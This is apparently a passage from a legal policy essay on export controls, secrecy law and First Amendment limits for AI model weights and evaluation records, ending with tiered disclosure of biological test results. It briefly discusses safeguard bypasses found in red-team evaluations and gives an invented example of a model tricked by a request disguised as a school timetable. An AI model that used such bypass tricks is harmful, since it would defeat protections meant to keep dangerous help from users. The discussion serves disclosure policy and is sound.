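Commerce could argue that the risk of distillation makes giving access to a model equivalent to releasing its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. An expert can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay concludes that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release either.

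The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation is now an established industrial practice and may be easier than reconstructing a large program. But a typical customer asks far too few questions to distil a model. The argument would support limiting the volume of use, or acting against a suspected distiller, much better than it would support banning a single question.

The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user certainly receives the answer. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled weapon component, BIS would have a strong case. But most answers contain no such information, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying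 any controlled item that the information would help develop.

The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but sanctions law may not be a better basis than export control law for restricting access to models. The main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

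Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. It was still pending on 30 June 2026. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. But courts usually give little weight to bills that have not passed, because some members may only want to confirm a power that already exists. The old advisory opinions are therefore better evidence of BIS's current power.

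BIS took a more cautious approach in its November 2026 rule. The rule restricts remote access to chips by requiring a licence to export or transfer them if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Because the rule applies when a physical item changes hands or changes its use, BIS does not have to treat a login as an export. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns chips and servers, so the rule does not resolve whether access to a model is an export.

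No court has resolved the question either. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. Legion argued that the government had exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also raised the protection for informational materials. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated and did not sue.

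Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer at any time. A challenge would be difficult because the Export Control Reform Act largely exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. A challenger would mostly have to show that the government lacked the power to send the letter or that it had violated the Constitution, which raises separate questions about free speech. A developer losing revenue every day also has good reason to settle before a judge rules.

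Under current rules, the Commerce Department has a strong claim to control weights, including access by foreign employees who handle them directly, and a weak claim to control ordinary online use. A hacker who gets past a model's safeguards online can do damage without having the weights, but the developer can still cut off that hacker's access, so it makes sense to regulate access and weights differently. Exporting weights needs prior permission. For access, Congress could create a power to suspend a model quickly, provided that the government shows the developer its evidence, limits the suspension to the danger and ends it by a fixed date unless a court agrees to an extension. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

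### Published weights and the controls that remain

American export rules do not apply to technology or software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Anyone in Beijing can therefore download an American open-weight model without an export licence. The exclusion protects free access to information and spares officials from policing every textbook and public website. Some open-weight licences limit who may redistribute the model, so those weights may not count as published, but BIS has generally treated open-weight models as outside its controls.

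The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion because Fable 5 was so widely available. The exclusion seems unlikely to apply to the weights, since Anthropic had distributed access to the model but never the weights file.

Because of the exclusion for published weights, ECCN 4E091 would have required a developer to get a licence to send one encrypted copy of its weights to a bank in Mexico, but not to post the same weights on the internet, where any government or criminal group could download them. BIS was right to leave weaker closed models alone, but that does not justify letting a developer publish a model far more dangerous than anything already available. Export control handles that case badly because it treats publication as either harmless or outside its scope.

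Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most obvious one, since training and running a model both require chips. Under the November rule, the threshold for one data centre or a linked group is 12 million units of total processing performance (BIS's measure of computing power), or roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips.

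A cluster of that size is useful for training models and serving many customers. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older chips, so a hostile user could run a published model at a small fraction of the threshold. The rule may slow the development of the next Chinese model, but it does little about the copies of K3 that people already have.

A government can also intervene before a model is published, while the developer still holds the only copies, by testing it, asking for changes or restricting its release. After publication, an export rule can at most make large-scale use expensive. Early intervention only helps with models made in countries that are willing to act.

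### Export lists in the EU, the UK and China

No other major government appears to have had a category like ECCN 4E091. The EU and UK dual-use lists are similar and cover many computers, chips and related technologies, but neither appears to have an entry for model weights. Both regimes exclude information in the public domain, and both allow the authorities to require a licence for an unlisted item if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, for certain destinations, to military use. A European government could use such a power to stop Mistral from sending closed weights to a weapons laboratory, but would find it harder to block a sale to an ordinary company with poor security.

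Under EU law, making technology available electronically to someone outside the EU is also an export. This clearly covers a download of weights, but a chat with a model on a European server raises the same question as in the United States. EU law has no general equivalent of the American deemed export, so a laboratory in Paris would not normally need an export licence to let an Indian employee work with the weights.

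China restricts the export of some AI technology through a separate catalogue. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology and certain AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. The catalogue does not seem to name the weights of general-purpose language models, and Chinese companies have published many of them. Beijing could start restricting them if it came to see its best models as strategic assets or as dangerous. A country that relies on Chinese open models as insurance against American restrictions can keep the versions it has already downloaded, but has no guarantee of getting later ones.

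### Whether evaluation records are controlled technology

ECCN 4E091 covered only weights, not evaluation records. The records could still count as technology if they contain information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS reads this narrowly, requiring that the information be specifically responsible for the feature that makes the item controlled. Technology for "use" also normally has to cover everything from installation and operation to repair and refurbishment, so a clever prompt that helps someone operate a model does not meet that definition.

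Whether export controls apply to an evaluation record therefore depends largely on which item the record is about. No listed category now covers frontier models, so information about how to test one is probably unrestricted for most destinations. But a record may also contain information about pathogens, chemical weapons or hacking tools, and American rules already control some of that information, whether a person or a model wrote it.

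| Part of the record | Could it be controlled technology? |
|---|---|
| Scores and conclusions | Very unlikely, because they do not explain how to make or run anything |
| Threat model | Only if it includes technical details of a weapon |
| Tasks and answer keys | Yes, if the answers explain how to produce a controlled item |
| Elicitation methods | Possibly, if the model itself became a controlled item and the method involved further training |
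| Transcripts | Yes, if the model's output includes controlled information |
| Software flaws found | Usually not if shared to get them fixed, because the rules on hacking tools exempt vulnerability disclosure |

Rozenshtein's theory about individual answers fits transcripts better than it fits access to a model. An official can read an existing transcript and decide whether it contains, say, a working method for producing a listed toxin, without having to guess what a future user might ask.

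An American evaluator that wants to send such a transcript to the UK's AI Security Institute, or show it to a French colleague in its own office, may first need to check whether it needs a licence. It can avoid most of these checks by separating the sensitive passages from the scores and methods. It should not rely on the exclusion for published information, even though the export regulations might require a licence to share a dangerous answer key privately with British government experts but not to post it on a public website.

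## Secrecy orders and the free-speech limits on them

US export rules do not apply to published information, so the government needs another power to stop publication. The United States has three ways of making information secret: ordinary classification, the Restricted Data rules for nuclear information, and secrecy orders on patent applications. Ordinary classification does not cover a company's independent work. The other two do, but the Restricted Data rules apply only to nuclear information, and secrecy orders apply only to inventions for which somebody seeks a patent. An order that stops publication must also satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech.

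### Ordinary classification

Most American state secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It lets an official classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must concern a subject listed in the order, such as military plans, intelligence methods or weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

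President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless it revealed classified information the researcher had received, or the government acquired a property interest in it, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The present wording is less direct but leads to much the same result.

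If a developer trains a model with its own money and data, officials cannot classify the weights just because the model is dangerous. They could classify a version that the developer built for an intelligence agency or fine-tuned on secret documents, since the weights might reveal the documents' contents. The same rule applies to evaluation records. A developer's own test is normally unclassified, but officials can classify the questions and results of a test that a government laboratory designs and runs.

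The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. This helps with records that are dangerous only in combination, but it covers only collections the government owns or controls. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, though outsiders can rarely check whether they comply.

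### Restricted Data

Congress went much further with nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it replaced with a similar act in 1954. The law's "Restricted Data" category covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information fitting this definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official decision. Lawyers call such information "born classified" or "born secret". The government does not have to own it, so a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created Restricted Data.

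The act restricts the physicist from sharing the data with anyone else, but it does not forbid the work itself. It is a crime to communicate the data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that it will be used to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

In practice the government has mostly requested secrecy. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the late 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges after a similar request. Under regulations in force since 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and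 must do so personally and in writing. Quist dates the first such decision, which covered part of a laser method for separating isotopes, to June 2001. These decisions fit awkwardly with a statute that makes information secret automatically, but they at least tell a company whether its information is restricted.

Scientists kept some nuclear results secret before any law required it. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. A competent team would have learned which approach to take from the American result, even though it was not a weapon. An evaluation record identifying the one elicitation method that worked could be equally useful to a well-equipped rival.

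However, a Russian expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were publishing and concluded that the United States had classified the subject. Readers may draw a similar conclusion if a developer that usually publishes its biological test results suddenly omits them.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The Patent Office must issue the order if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, even if the inventor has never worked for the government. Each order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed.

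The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1980 that the secrecy-order system was "heavily weighted against private inventors". The number of orders in force had risen from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then fell and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had a right to seek compensation, but the committee heard of only 29 claims since 1945, and the agencies had denied ten of them.

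Orders could also outlast the reason for them. In 1963 a secrecy order covered a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 military aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, partly because it faced a bill of around $650,000 for destroying the waste, but the order stayed in force until 1975.

Patent secrecy orders barely affect frontier models, because a developer can avoid them by not applying for a patent. Developers already keep closed weights as trade secrets, and a patent would require them to publish how an invention works. An order might cover a new chip or training method, but would hardly ever cover a weight file or an evaluation record.

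| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data | Patent secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Listed national security matters | Nuclear weapons, material and energy | Inventions in patent applications |
| Trigger | An official's decision | The content of the information | A defence agency's request |
| Reaches independent private work | No | Yes | Yes, once somebody applies for a patent |
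| Privately trained weights | No | Possibly, if they contain nuclear weapons data | Very unlikely |
| A developer's own evaluation records | No | Yes, for secret nuclear details | Very unlikely |

### United States v. Progressive

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He had read public sources, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and worked out in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works.

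The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that some of the information was public, but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson, *AI “Born Secret”?*). The magazine replied that the Atomic Energy Act was broad enough to ban protected speech and too vague to tell citizens what they could say. In March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that normally lasts until the trial. He had misgivings, but found the act neither vague nor overbroad.

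The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a private researcher, containing essentially the same information. The government dropped the case and the injunction ended. No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, so it does not bind other judges. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

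The Energy Department nevertheless told Congress that the act had been an effective legal mechanism. At a hearing described by the House Committee on Government Operations, Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that the department relied on the threat of the law rather than the law itself. A department lawyer conceded that this might well be true. The earlier magazine and centrifuge cases support McCloskey's point, since nobody in them made the government prove anything.

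The committee also asked why the government had abandoned its policy of neither confirming nor denying such articles. To win the injunction, Defense Secretary Harold Brown had sworn that Morland correctly described, in general, the weapon's basic principles. His statement confirmed the article for foreign readers who might have doubted a freelance journalist. Officials also kept a critical letter from four government-laboratory scientists classified after national publications had printed it in full, then declassified it the day before a hearing.

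Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, testified that public material "cannot effectively, let alone constitutionally, be later rebottled as a secret". Courts had not gone that far. In *Knopf v. Colby* (1975), an appeals court held that a leak does not by itself put classified information in the public domain, because readers trust an official's confirmation more than a rumour. The same reasoning applies to evaluation records, since a rumour that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards is less useful to an attacker than a government test report showing that it works.

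The case is a closer precedent for evaluation records than for weights. Morland's article explained something that another person could work out and publish independently, as Hansen did. If the government sued to suppress a report on how to bypass a model's safeguards, it would similarly risk confirming that the method works. Nobody can work out a model's weights independently, so an early injunction against releasing them would be more likely to be effective, at least until a rival developer published a comparable model.

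### When a model or a nuclear test could be Restricted Data

If a model tells a user how to build a nuclear weapon, the answer may well be Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights might be Restricted Data too, if nuclear information is embedded in them and the public can retrieve it. They think perhaps only the outputs would be secret if the developer can prevent the model from revealing the information, as with a filter on a closed model.

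This makes sense as policy but is hard to find in the statute, which defines Restricted Data by its subject, not by how accessible it is. A bomb design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. The ban on communicating the data leads to a similar result more simply. A developer that keeps its weights private and blocks dangerous answers has probably not communicated anything to the public, but one that publishes the weights may have.

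It is also unclear when weights "contain" a bomb design. If a model has memorised a secret passage and can reproduce it, the file contains the passage in much the way it would contain a memorised song lyric. But a capable model might instead derive a design from textbook physics, even if that design appears nowhere in its training data. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work. Nobody would say that Phillips's mind was Restricted Data before he wrote the paper, and by the same reasoning a model that can derive a design does not contain Restricted Data until it produces one. Publishing that model could be just as dangerous as publishing one that had memorised the design, so a law that covers only data is poorly suited to weights that make it possible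 to derive a design.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the data would be used to do so. As Zhang and Henderson read the decision, Warren inferred this largely from how dangerous the information was. They add that a developer that has publicly warned about its models' nuclear risks would find it harder to plead ignorance. If so, the law gives developers a reason to avoid testing for nuclear abilities, or at least to avoid recording the results. Congress could remove that incentive by protecting developers who test in good faith and promptly report the results to the government.

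A nuclear evaluation can create Restricted Data even if the model contains none. To grade an answer about weapon design, an evaluator needs a correct answer to compare it with, and that correct answer is Restricted Data, whoever wrote it, unless the government has declassified it. A private evaluator may have no way of knowing whether an answer is still restricted, because some of the guides that list the secret details are classified. A score alone, such as 40 out of 100, reveals no design and should fall outside the category. Developers would be wise to leave the most sensitive questions to government experts with security clearances, who can use classified benchmarks and report a general result.

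Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models. They also warn that the Atomic Energy Act may displace state laws on nuclear risks from AI. They doubt that restricting information will remain the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest putting more effort into preventing later steps toward harm, such as acquiring plutonium or enriched uranium for nuclear weapons.

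The Atomic Energy Act has no counterpart for biology or cyberattacks, so a complete method for making a dangerous virus is not born secret, and neither is a program that can shut down a power grid. The strictest American secrecy rule applies to nuclear weapons, whose materials are very hard to get, but not to cyberattacks, for which knowledge and software may be nearly all an attacker needs.

### Source code and the First Amendment

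American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Courts often treat his wording as the standard for national security cases, and Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met it.

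Courts apply two main tests to other restrictions on speech. A law that targets what people say usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Laws often fail this test. They often pass intermediate scrutiny, which applies when a law targets something else and only incidentally burdens speech. It requires an important government interest and a burden on speech no greater than necessary.

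The leading cases on software come from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish its source code or the paper describing it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left open whether object code, the machine-readable form of a program, was also speech.

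Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that *Bernstein* has no legal force. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before they ruled. Other courts have still cited it widely.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. A different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the code was speech but allowed the restriction because the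 order targeted the program's function. The popular slogan "code is speech" is therefore an incomplete summary of these cases, since a court can accept that code is speech and still uphold a restriction on it.

### Whether weights are speech

Courts have protected source code as speech because programmers write it partly for other people to read. The case against giving weights the same protection starts with the fact that nobody writes or reads them that way. Rozenshtein compares weights with object code and argues that they mainly serve to make a computer do something. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise concludes that releasing weights is conduct rather than speech.

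Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech just because they can communicate how the model works. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works but does not make the padlock speech. If it did, almost any object or action would count as speech, including a bank robbery that taught bystanders how to rob a bank.

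This view still limits the government. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because players cannot read its object code. If someone published weights as a protest against regulation, he thinks the First Amendment would apply but a well-designed safety rule could survive.

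The opposing argument treats a language model as a representation of human expression. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that weights should not be compared with a program, because the algorithms that run a model are instructions while the weights are data that encode a large body of speech. People choose that speech, and their editorial judgement affects the model's answers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court indicated that selecting and presenting other people's speech can be expressive even when algorithms do much of the selecting and presenting.

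Paradis also has a good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, but a law against selling discs of a certain song would plainly restrict speech. Music often has no literal meaning, and the First Amendment still protects it. He notes that China checks language models for political ideas, which would make little sense if models expressed none.

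The disc comparison is imperfect because a disc reproduces a particular song that a musician chose to record, whereas a model can produce contradictory answers that its developer never imagined and may reject. Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, rewarding solutions that work. An ability to break into servers learned this way looks much less like an edited collection of other people's speech. Paradis limits his argument to language models, so a specialised tool for designing proteins might get only whatever protection scientific data has.

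A developer that makes this argument also takes a risk in its copyright cases, because songwriters could quote it as evidence that the weights contain copies of their lyrics.

Lawyers also disagree about how far the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what models may produce. Salib replies that speech needs a protected speaker, which a model is not, so its outputs get only the weaker protection that the law gives to tools for speaking and to listeners. If Barthold is right, a ban on publishing weights would restrict a means of producing protected speech, even if the weights themselves are not expressive.

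Both camps leave room for safety rules, and a rule's purpose may matter more than whether weights count as speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay by Salib, Rozenshtein and the law professor Doni Bloomfield, argues that a law against AI criticism of the government should fail whether or not weights are speech. But it also argues that a rule against releasing models that help cause mass casualties regulates what the weights can do, and would survive intermediate scrutiny. Paradis accepts that national security laws sometimes survive even strict scrutiny.

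The functional view seems stronger for a rule based on a tested hacking or weapons ability than for one based on a model's size or training data, which would also catch harmless models and could interfere with editorial choices. A government that wants to restrict weights therefore needs good evaluation records to justify the restriction in court.

### Classifying AI research and licensing the release of weights

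Congress could extend the nuclear approach to certain AI research, making it secret from the moment it is created. Mark (2025) examines this idea and a licensing system for models in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which is intended as a starting point for further work. Mark concludes that the First Amendment may protect algorithms and outputs to some degree, but does not rule out regulation.

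A law that classified private AI research would probably lead to traditional prior restraints. Marking a researcher's paper as secret does not stop a journal from printing it, so the government would eventually have to ask a judge to block publication, as it did in 1979. It would then need to show that this particular paper would cause grave harm. The evidence of danger is more mixed for AI than it was for the hydrogen bomb, whose destructive power was well known by 1979. The break-in at Hugging Face was real, but a paper on a more efficient training method is many steps away from any attack.

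Research papers and training code are also much closer to Bernstein's source code than weights are, because people write them for other people to read. Classifying research would therefore restrict the most clearly protected material, and would leave a developer free to publish a finished model unless Congress covered weights separately.

Secrecy can slow useful work too. The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that strict separation between research groups had delayed the American atomic bomb, because scientists who each knew part of the answer could not combine what they knew. Quist also records that Szilard was among the first to press for keeping nuclear results secret, so he did not oppose secrecy in general. AI safety researchers would face the same problem if they could not read about the methods used in the models they were trying to make safe.

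The government's best precedent is perhaps *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the training would lead to an imminent attack. This suggests that judges will accept some predictions about security. But the ban covered only help coordinated with those groups and left people free to write and speak independently, so the case supports a ban on sending weights to a terrorist group better than it supports a general ban on publishing research.

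Licensing is a more promising way to control weights because it can focus on the release of a tested model. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because courts could strike down a system without these protections if they decide that weights are speech, and the protections would be worth having even if the Constitution did not require them.

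The main model for such safeguards is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to ban a film, and to prove its case there. Any restriction before the court's decision had to be brief. In later cases the Court also objected to licensing rules that gave officials unlimited discretion.

Under these principles, an agency might have 45 days to examine an open-weight model and its evaluation records. To refuse a licence, the agency would have to name the dangerous ability, show the developer the evidence, and persuade a judge that the model would add to what people could already download. Lutnick offered Anthropic no comparable process in his June 2026 letters.

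Nobody can recall dangerous weights once a developer has published them, whereas a court can still stop later showings of an indecent film if a censor misses its deadline. The agency should therefore be able to ask a judge for a short extension of its deadline when it has found specific signs of danger. But repeated extensions would amount to a ban without a ruling, so the law would need to limit their number.

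Congress would probably have to create this system. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize regulation of great economic importance, and in 2024 judges stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) describes the Court's rulings as leaving a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models.

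### Why an evaluation report may have stronger protection

People write evaluation reports to communicate their findings, and a report that criticises a powerful company's product, or a government's decision to allow it, is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. Whatever courts decide about weights, a ban on publishing such a report would face the full presumption against prior restraints. The government would need to show much more than that the findings were alarming or commercially damaging.

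The policy case for restricting weights is also stronger than the case for suppressing reports that outsiders use to hold developers to account. A statute that banned the release of "weights and associated evaluation data" in one clause would ignore this difference, and a court might strike down the ban on evaluation data.

Free-speech protection varies across the parts of the record. The threat model, scores and conclusions are ordinary speech about a matter of public concern. A program that automatically attacks a model's safeguards resembles the DVD program, and a court could allow a restriction aimed at what the program does. A transcript is harder to classify because a model wrote much of it. But when a researcher selects passages and publishes them to support a criticism, the selection is the researcher's own expression.

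Answer keys and working attack instructions are the hardest cases. Paradis notes that appeals courts have given governments considerable leeway to punish people for distributing instructions for tax evasion, illegal drugs or murder for hire. In the best-known case, *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the publisher of a manual for contract killers had conceded, for that stage of the lawsuit, that it intended to help criminals. An evaluator who publishes a flaw so that others can fix it has the opposite purpose. A narrow order to remove the few lines that make an attack work would be easier to defend than an order covering the whole report, and the public could still read the conclusion.

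Free-speech protection also depends on who is speaking. People who accept access to government secrets can sign away some of their freedom to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the approval his contract required. An outside journalist is in a stronger position. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call of public concern, because he had played no part in recording it. A journalist who received a leaked evaluation record could rely on that case, although the risk of prosecution would be greater if the record contained secret national security material.

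The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not stop a developer from choosing to stay silent. It also gives the public no general right to see a private company's records. It can help a company resist disclosure, because it restricts laws that force people to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A law requiring companies to publish factual test results should be easier to defend than one requiring them to explain their opinions on a political controversy. A law requiring them to give existing records to a regulator in confidence should be easier still to defend.

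## Which parts of an evaluation record can be shared, and with whom

Under American law, a developer may publish most of an evaluation record or keep it private. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers give their fullest reports to a regulator, not to the public. What outsiders see therefore depends mostly on voluntary guidelines and contracts. Some of these are meant to keep dangerous details from attackers, and others to give readers enough detail to judge whether a test was good.

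### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the results of biological tests into information for the public, for trusted networks and for a few private recipients. The forum wants to limit information hazards and "attention hazards", the risk of drawing attackers to a promising idea even without giving them the details. As a precaution, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe.

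The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the type of participants, the main findings, the study's limitations and full results on public benchmarks. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, may also see complete threat models, detailed methods and an outline of how the evaluators enhanced the model. The private tier covers specific weaknesses, private test sets and the data used to make a model better at a biological test. Only those who need this information to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency, should get it.

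How widely eight of the 18 items should be shared can depend on the test result. If a test finds no dangerous ability, some experts want more openness about everything, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This makes sense for the test itself, but a developer that releases such a model is relying on its safeguards. The best evidence about those safeguards is the list of weaknesses that the forum wants to keep private.

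Elicitation is the most disputed item. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the forum suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. That would help readers spot a low-effort test without revealing the best prompts.

### Sorting an invented record

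As a harmless example, suppose that sourdough starter, the mixture of flour, water and wild yeast that makes bread rise, were a dangerous organism. A developer tests whether its model, Baker-2, could help a novice revive a dying starter. The developer uses a public quiz and 50 private questions, and further trains a copy of the model on 2,000 bakers' notes. Baker-2 scores 66% on the private questions, compared with 58% for professional bakers. The evaluators find that its safeguards fail if the user formats a request as a school timetable.

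| Part of the record | Public | Trusted networks | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Could the model help a novice revive a starter? | The exact step at which novices fail | Usually nothing more |
| Tasks and grading | The quiz, and one private question with the type of flour blacked out | How bakers wrote and checked the private questions | The other 49 questions and the answer key |
| Model and settings | Baker-2, with safeguards off | Technical details of the test setup | Usually nothing more |
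| Elicitation | 40 hours of work, a search tool and extra training | An outline of the extra training | The 2,000 notes |
| Transcripts | A short, redacted passage | Redacted logs that explain the method | Logs that reveal answers or the timetable trick |
| Scores | 66%, against 58% for bakers | Results for each kind of task | Usually nothing more |
| Weaknesses found | Usually nothing until fixed | An unnamed model can be tricked by a disguised request | The timetable trick and the name of the model |
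| Conclusions | Overall risk level and the limits of the test | Detailed reasoning | Usually nothing more |

The forum does not list transcripts, so their place in the table is a judgement. A transcript can contain a harmless score, a private question and a working attack, so the whole transcript should stay in the tier that its most sensitive passage requires until someone edits it.

The forum's advice on naming the model is inconsistent. It recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help with the problem, but elsewhere advises against publishing which model has a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. Hiding the name is practical for an independent evaluator that tests several models, but not for Baker-2's developer, whose report is obviously about Baker-2. The developer would have to leave out the weakness instead.

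The forum suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry and stops temporary secrecy from becoming permanent. But if people can download Baker-2's weights, old copies will still respond to the timetable trick after a year, and the trick may work on other companies' models too. It would be safer to review the case at the deadline than to publish automatically, and to warn other developers well before then.

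### What STREAM asks developers to publish

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests whose 28 criteria helped define the parts of a record, focuses on what readers need from a report. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It measures how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could score highly by honestly describing a poor test.

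*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Group of criteria | What the developer should report | An omission in the 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question | None gave a sample question |
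| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, who graded them and how | OpenAI did not explain how an easier answer format could affect o3's virology score |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, safeguards, and methods used to get its best performance | None described the methods in full |
| Performance | Average or best scores, margins of error, results under other conditions | OpenAI and Anthropic gave no margins of error on a virology test |
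| Baseline | How people, or another useful comparison, performed | Google DeepMind left out expert scores |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would disprove them, disagreements, and time allowed for review | None said concretely what would disprove its conclusions |

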